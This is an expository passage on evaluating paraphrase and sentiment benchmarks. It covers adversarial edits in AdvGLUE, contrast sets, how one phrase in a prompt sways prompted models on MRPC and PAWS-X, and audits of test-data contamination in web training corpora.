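An automatic edit entered the benchmark only if it caused errors in three models, one based on BERT and two on RoBERTa, so these figures don't estimate how often a model fails on edited text. This selection partly explains the low scores of new copies of BERT and RoBERTa. The scores of ELECTRA, T5 and ALBERT are fairer evidence because the edits weren't selected for causing errors in those models. On SST-2, the automatic attacks changed a correct answer 63% of the time on average, but they did so with a sentence that passed all the filters only 6.5% of the time.

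Those filters removed around 90% of the edits. The paper's abstract says these edits changed the meaning or misled human annotators. But according to the breakdown later in the paper, automatic checks had already removed 60 to 80% of the edits for failing to fool all three models or altering too many words. People then rejected many of the rest. On the SST-2 sentences that survived, a single annotator matched the majority 87% of the time, so the best model was still about 20 points behind people on text that people could read.

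AdvGLUE also includes sentences from hand-written templates that test negation and the order of events, whether or not they fooled a model. Averaged over SST-2, QQP and a question-answering task, BERT got 16% of them right and T5 got 69%. Unlike the figures for automatic edits, this gap can't come from choosing sentences that fooled BERT, though the average combines results for negation and the order of events.

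All the automatic edits are meant to leave the correct label unchanged. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed contrast sets, in which experts make small edits to test examples that usually change the correct label. The experts do this without checking how any model handles the edited examples. One original example is a negative IMDb review of a film whose many jokes fail to connect with the audience. In the edited version, the jokes are hilarious and connect deeply with the audience, so the correct label is positive. Socher and colleagues' 21 negated sentences, on which word counting did badly, follow much the same idea.

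A model counts as consistent only if it labels every version in the set correctly, so it can't succeed by relying on words that all the versions share. Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, including IMDb but not SST-2, and found that performance fell by up to 25%. For many of the datasets, one person could produce 1,000 examples in about a week. The researchers caution that although a contrast set can reveal a model's failures, a high score doesn't prove the model has none, because nobody can write down every small change that would alter a review's meaning.

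## Prompted language models and exposure to the test data

A fine-tuned model learns MRPC's standard from thousands of labelled pairs. Most people now use language models without further training, by typing a request in ordinary words. To test a prompted model on MRPC, a researcher puts both sentences into a question such as "Do these two sentences mean the same thing?" and compares the answer with the official label. The score then depends partly on how strictly the model interprets "the same", which the question doesn't define. It may also depend on whether the model's training data included the test pairs or similar ones.

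### A pair with two defensible answers

In one MRPC pair, both sentences report Charles Prince's appointment as Mr. Weill's successor, but only the second calls him Weill's "longtime confidant". The first sentence doesn't entail the second, so the two are not strictly equivalent. MRPC's raters used a looser standard, whether both sentences report the same news, and labeled the pair equivalent. A prompted model that applies the strict standard and answers "no" is therefore marked wrong.

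A fine-tuned model rarely has this problem. Its training set contains about 2,500 positive pairs, many of them with a similar addition, so it learns that pairs with an extra detail of this size are usually labeled "equivalent".

Ordinary English doesn't settle the matter either. Wahle gives the example of "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick", which are close to equivalent if the listener knows which dog the speaker has. But the same substitution can change the meaning of other sentences, since someone who dislikes chihuahuas may still love dogs. Context determines how much detail can change without changing the meaning, and a pair of isolated news sentences provides very little of it.

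### Changing one phrase in the question

Michail and colleagues measured how much the wording of a prompt matters. They gave Llama 3 Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, three versions of a short prompt that differed only in how they described the task. Each version asked for a yes or no on whether two sentences were "paraphrases", "semantically equivalent" or "expressing the same content", using one of the three phrases. They then repeated the test with four examples in each prompt.

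The table gives the share of wrong answers on MRPC's test set (1,730 pairs in the copy used) and on PAWS-X (14,000 pairs in seven languages). The last two columns show whether a model more often wrongly rejects or wrongly accepts equivalence. The first is the share of equivalent sentences from an annotation manual that the model rejected, and the second is the share of clearly different STS-B pairs that it accepted.

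| Wording | Examples | MRPC error | PAWS-X error | Equivalent sentences rejected | Different sentences accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "paraphrases" | 0 | 23.6% | 44.7% | 9.0% | 12.9% |
| "semantically equivalent" | 0 | 45.9% | 40.7% | 34.7% | 2.4% |
| "expressing the same content" | 0 | 37.5% | 38.1% | 35.3% | 3.5% |
| "paraphrases" | 4 | 33.2% | 39.0% | 29.9% | 3.5% |
| "semantically equivalent" | 4 | 45.2% | 34.1% | 40.1% | 3.1% |
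| "expressing the same content" | 4 | 46.7% | 33.2% | 50.9% | 2.4% |
| Always "yes" | – | 33.0% | 56.0% | 0% | 100% |
| Always "no" | – | 67.0% | 44.0% | 100% | 0% |

Replacing "paraphrases" with "semantically equivalent" in the prompt nearly doubled the model's error on MRPC, even though MRPC's raters were given the second phrase. The model got about 794 pairs wrong, while a system that always answers "yes" would get only the 571 non-equivalent pairs wrong. The model must therefore have rejected at least 223 equivalent pairs. The real number is probably far higher, since with this prompt the model also rejected a third of the manual's equivalent sentences and almost all of the clearly different ones.

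The prompts rank in nearly the reverse order on PAWS-X. Those with the lowest and highest error on MRPC swap places, and the one that was best on MRPC does no better than always answering "no". PAWS has a stricter standard than MRPC, so no single wording can suit both datasets, and the reversal is what one would expect if the prompts mostly change how strict the model is.

Strictness doesn't fully explain Llama 3's errors, though. Even with the best prompt, its error rate on PAWS-X was 33.2%, compared with 15.2% for the much smaller XLM-R fine-tuned on PAWS. Llama 3 had trouble with these pairs whether the wording was loose or strict, so the problem looks more like a weakness in judging them.

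### What examples in the prompt change

An older result shows the opposite tendency. In *Can ChatGPT Understand Too?*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2023), whose Vega v1 model led the GLUE leaderboard in 2022, compared the January 2023 version of ChatGPT with fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa. They asked ChatGPT whether two sentences "have the same semantics", using 25 pairs of each class from the development set. The last two columns are calculated from the accuracy and F1.

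| Prompt for ChatGPT on MRPC | Accuracy | F1 | Equivalent pairs accepted | Non-equivalent pairs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 66.0 | 72.1 | 88% | 44% |
| One example | 66.0 | 65.3 | 64% | 68% |
| Five examples | 76.0 | 77.8 | 84% | 68% |
| Question, answered step by step | 78.0 | 76.6 | 72% | 84% |
| Five examples with written reasoning | 82.0 | 81.6 | 80% | 84% |

Without examples in the prompt, ChatGPT labelled more than half of the non-equivalent pairs as equivalent. With one example, its accuracy stayed the same, but it labelled far fewer pairs as equivalent, so F1 fell by almost seven points. Longer prompts improved accuracy, but it never reached the 90.0% of the smaller fine-tuned BERT.

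These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and they were always rough. Each pair counts for four points in the last two columns, and an accuracy of 66% on 50 pairs has a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

Zhong and colleagues attribute ChatGPT's errors to fine differences in meaning. In both examples they give, the two sentences report a rise or a fall but give different amounts, and ChatGPT treated them as equivalent. This explanation may be right, but MRPC is a poor test of it. The original raters saw tags in place of sums of money, and they judged the PG&E pair equivalent even though its share prices also differ.

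On the other two tasks, ChatGPT was closer to the fine-tuned models. Given only the question, its accuracy was 78.0% on QQP (F1 79.3) and 92.0% on SST-2. Five examples raised these accuracies to 90.0% and 98.0%. Each figure again comes from 50 items. In a preliminary test, results differed only slightly across five wordings of the sentiment question. People broadly agree on what a favourable review is, so the wording matters less.

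Lemesle, Chevelu and colleagues (2025), in *Paraphrase Generation Evaluation Powered by an LLM*, used a more informative method on all 5,801 MRPC pairs and 8,000 PAWS pairs. Instead of reading only the model's answer, they took the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word and calculated:

score = log (probability of "yes" / probability of "no")

The model was Mistral 7B Instruct, and the plain prompt asked whether the two sentences "mean the same thing". A score above zero means that "yes" is more probable. A second prompt added examples, many of them chosen because the model had got them wrong with the plain prompt.

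| Prompt and dataset | Average score, equivalent pairs | Average score, non-equivalent pairs | Gap between the averages, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, MRPC | 20.0 | 4.4 | 1.24 |
| With examples, MRPC | 5.0 | −4.9 | 1.22 |
| Plain, PAWS | 22.0 | 12.8 | 0.87 |
| With examples, PAWS | 9.1 | −3.8 | 1.44 |

The last column is calculated from the published averages and spreads, and larger values mean the two classes overlap less. With the plain prompt, the average score was above zero even for non-equivalent pairs. At a score of 4.4, "yes" is about 80 times as probable as "no". With the examples, the average for non-equivalent pairs fell below zero on both datasets.

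On MRPC, however, the examples made the model stricter but left its separation of the two classes almost unchanged. That isn't surprising, because three experts had labelled the examples by their own standard, which could hardly teach the model the standard MRPC's raters used. On PAWS, the examples also improved the separation.

Prompted models differ in which answer they favour. Llama 3 leaned towards "not equivalent" when the prompt's wording sounded strict, while ChatGPT and Mistral leaned towards "equivalent" when asked a plain question. Adding examples to the prompt mostly pushed all three towards "not equivalent".

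### Stating the standard

Researchers who need a particular standard can write it into the prompt. *SPARTA* (2025), a study of attacks on image-analysis systems, compares a bare yes-or-no question with a prompt that has ten examples and defines each score from 1 to 5. With the longer prompt, a rewording counts as valid only if it gets a 5.

A prompted model can do very well when the people who judge its answers and the people who use them want the same thing. *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue* (2026) reports a test of how well models could identify machine-written continuations of a conversation that matched what a person had really said. On 400 items that the researchers labelled by hand, GPT-4o was right 98% of the time, compared with 85% for a model trained on entailment data. The sentences were short, and the share of paraphrases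 among them isn't given, so 98% may be easier to reach than it sounds. It is still far above any prompted score on MRPC in the tables above.

Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and the first ChatGPT are also much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. A current model would probably be better at separating equivalent pairs from non-equivalent ones, but a one-line question still doesn't specify how much extra detail a rater accepted in 2005.

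### Which test labels were already public

Contamination is the presence of test examples or their labels in a model's training data. It matters more for prompted models than it did for BERT. BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia, while newer models are trained on huge collections of web text that can include copies of the benchmarks.

The test labels that Wang and colleagues obtained for CoLA, QQP, MNLI and WNLI had never been public, but the other five tasks reuse data that was at least partly public. MRPC's labels have been available since 2005 and SST-2's since 2013. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) lists GitHub copies of the test files for MRPC, SST-2, STS-B and one of the older test sets that make up RTE. For QNLI it lists only a development file.

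QQP's test labels are private, but this protects only test-set results from contamination. Development labels are public for every GLUE task, and Zhong and colleagues, like many others, tested on development data.

### Sentences without labels

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* examines C4, a filtered collection of web pages that Google built to train its T5 models. The researchers searched it for GLUE's test sentences, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. They found 200 of SST-2's 1,821 test sentences (11.0%). Of MRPC's 1,725 test pairs, they found the first sentence in 46 cases and the second sentence in 46 (2.7% each).

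None of these matches included a label. The researchers also took phrases from the files on GitHub and looked for them in Common Crawl, the unfiltered web archive from which C4 was made. They checked the matching pages by hand and found no copy of a labelled GLUE dataset.

Seeing an MRPC sentence in training data without its label reveals little about the label. The sentences come from news articles, so a model probably saw the sentence in the original article, which doesn't show whether a rater thought it equivalent to a sentence from another newspaper. SST-2 sentences, however, come from film reviews, and the rest of a review often makes clear whether the critic liked the film. A model may therefore have learned something close to the SST-2 label without being trained on the dataset.

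*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) describes a stricter search of four collections used to train language models. The search counted a test pair only if both sentences appeared in the same document. For MRPC, this is a much better sign that the dataset was copied, because the two sentences in a pair normally come from different articles.

| Collection | MRPC | PAWS | STS-B | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
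| C4 | 0.06% | 0.05% | 3.48% | 0.20% |
| OSCAR | 0.00% | 0.04% | 3.12% | 0.17% |
| The Pile | 0.64% | 0.25% | 11.09% | 0.13% |
| RedPajama | 1.16% | 0.35% | 9.86% | 67.47% |

The search found one MRPC pair in C4, none in OSCAR, 11 in The Pile and 20 in RedPajama. By comparison, it found most of the RTE test set (67%) in RedPajama. The researchers left out SST-2 because its inputs are single sentences, which can easily appear on the web for other reasons. They also didn't look for labels, which can take many forms, such as "entailment" or just "1". They describe their figures as an upper limit on exact copies, but the search would miss a lightly edited copy.

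*Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) compiles 566 reports from 23 contributors. Its tables list GLUE and PAWS as contaminated in C4, The Pile, OSCAR and a later version of RedPajama, and GLUE also in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But the tables count any contamination above 0% and treat GLUE as a single dataset, so an entry for GLUE could reflect thousands of RTE pairs or one MRPC pair.

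Outsiders can't search the training data of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they have to infer contamination from the models' output, for example by asking a model to complete a test item word for word. Sainz and colleagues caution that evidence from such different methods is hardly comparable.

### Sentences with labels

Labels can also reach a model through blogs and research papers that quote benchmark items as examples. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), an audit of more recent benchmarks, found that such quotations were one source of contamination, and that most of the contaminated items appeared with their correct answers. Papers on paraphrase quote MRPC pairs with their labels too, so a model trained on enough of them will have been exposed to a few of the answers.

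Developers also add labelled examples to training data on purpose. In instruction tuning, they train a model on many tasks written as requests with answers, so that it learns to follow new instructions. Google's FLAN collection includes the training sets of MRPC, QQP, PAWS and SST-2 in this form. PromptSource, a public library of request templates for 279 datasets, covers MRPC and PAWS.

Training a language model on MRPC's training pairs is legitimate, but it gives the model the same chance BERT had to pick up the raters' habits. If a prompt then asks the model whether two sentences are equivalent without explaining the raters' standard, its score no longer measures how well a model does when it has to guess that standard.

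Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, call this task contamination, to distinguish it from leaked test items. They tested 12 models on 16 classification tasks and found that the models beat the baseline of always giving the most frequent answer more often on datasets released before their training data was collected than on newer ones. The newer datasets were no harder for fine-tuned models, so difficulty doesn't explain the gap.

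They also searched the small instruction sets used to turn Meta's LLaMA into two chat models, Alpaca and Vicuna. Alpaca's set contained eight examples of SST-2's task, and Alpaca scored 14.6% higher than LLaMA on SST-2. Neither set contained any MRPC examples, and both models scored at least slightly lower than LLaMA on it. These results support the theory only weakly, because Alpaca also gained 24.2% on a task for which the search found no examples, so gains can have other causes. Li and Flanigan also note that finding no examples doesn't prove there were none.

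The newest evidence concerns whole test sets. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some public models, when given one test question, wrote out others from the same test with their correct answers. On a programming benchmark, one model reproduced the next four problems in order, including a misspelling of "example". The paper proposes a score that counts every leaked item as wrong. If a model had trained on RedPajama and all 20 matching MRPC pairs had appeared there with their labels, this correction would lower its MRPC score by at most 1.2 points.

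A few scattered copies of the test data are also less harmful than concentrated exposure. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a family of English and French models, reports that including full test sets late in training substantially affected scores. The paper describes leakage that intense as unlikely in ordinary web data.

### What a prompted score can show

A low prompted score on MRPC is weak evidence that a model can't judge meaning. Llama 3 got 54% or 76% of the same pairs right depending on one phrase in the prompt. A researcher should check whether the errors are mostly in one direction. A model that rejects many equivalent pairs but accepts few non-equivalent ones is probably applying a stricter standard than the raters did. Scoring pairs by the probabilities of "yes" and "no" also helps, because AUROC can then measure how well the model ranks the pairs regardless of how strict it is. Errors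 in both directions, or failure under every wording, as with Llama 3 on PAWS-X, are stronger evidence that a model can't judge meaning.

The same problem affects comparisons of a model before and after it is modified. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026), which presents a method for removing chosen facts from a language model, uses MRPC and SST among its tests of whether the model keeps its other abilities. Using the same prompt both times removes some of the difficulty. But if the method made the model answer "no" more often, its MRPC score would fall even though its ability to compare sentences hadn't changed.

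A prompted model's high score is harder to interpret on MRPC than on SST-2. Crowdworkers matched 97.8% of SST-2's labels, so a model can score that well by reading the reviews correctly. On MRPC, crowdworkers given 20 practice examples matched 80.8% of the labels, and even their unanimous votes differed from the label about one time in ten. A model that scored above 90% when given only the question, with no examples, would be matching labels that careful readers don't reliably reproduce. The most likely explanation would be that it had trained on MRPC's labelled pairs. The audits suggest that wholesale copying from web text is improbable for the four collections searched, but they can't rule it out for models with undisclosed training data.

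New sentence pairs avoid this uncertainty. Lemesle and colleagues couldn't check what Mistral had been trained on, so they had two experts make 200 unpublished pairs, half of them paraphrases. "He can't take the joke" and "He can't take the joker" is one of the negative pairs. With the plain prompt, the average score was 19.9 for the paraphrases and −10.1 for the negative pairs, a gap of 2.8 standard deviations, more than twice the gap on MRPC. The experts had designed the pairs to be obvious to people, so they are easier to label than MRPC's near-paraphrases. But the model can't have memorised the new pairs, and it separated the two groups well without being told how strict to be.
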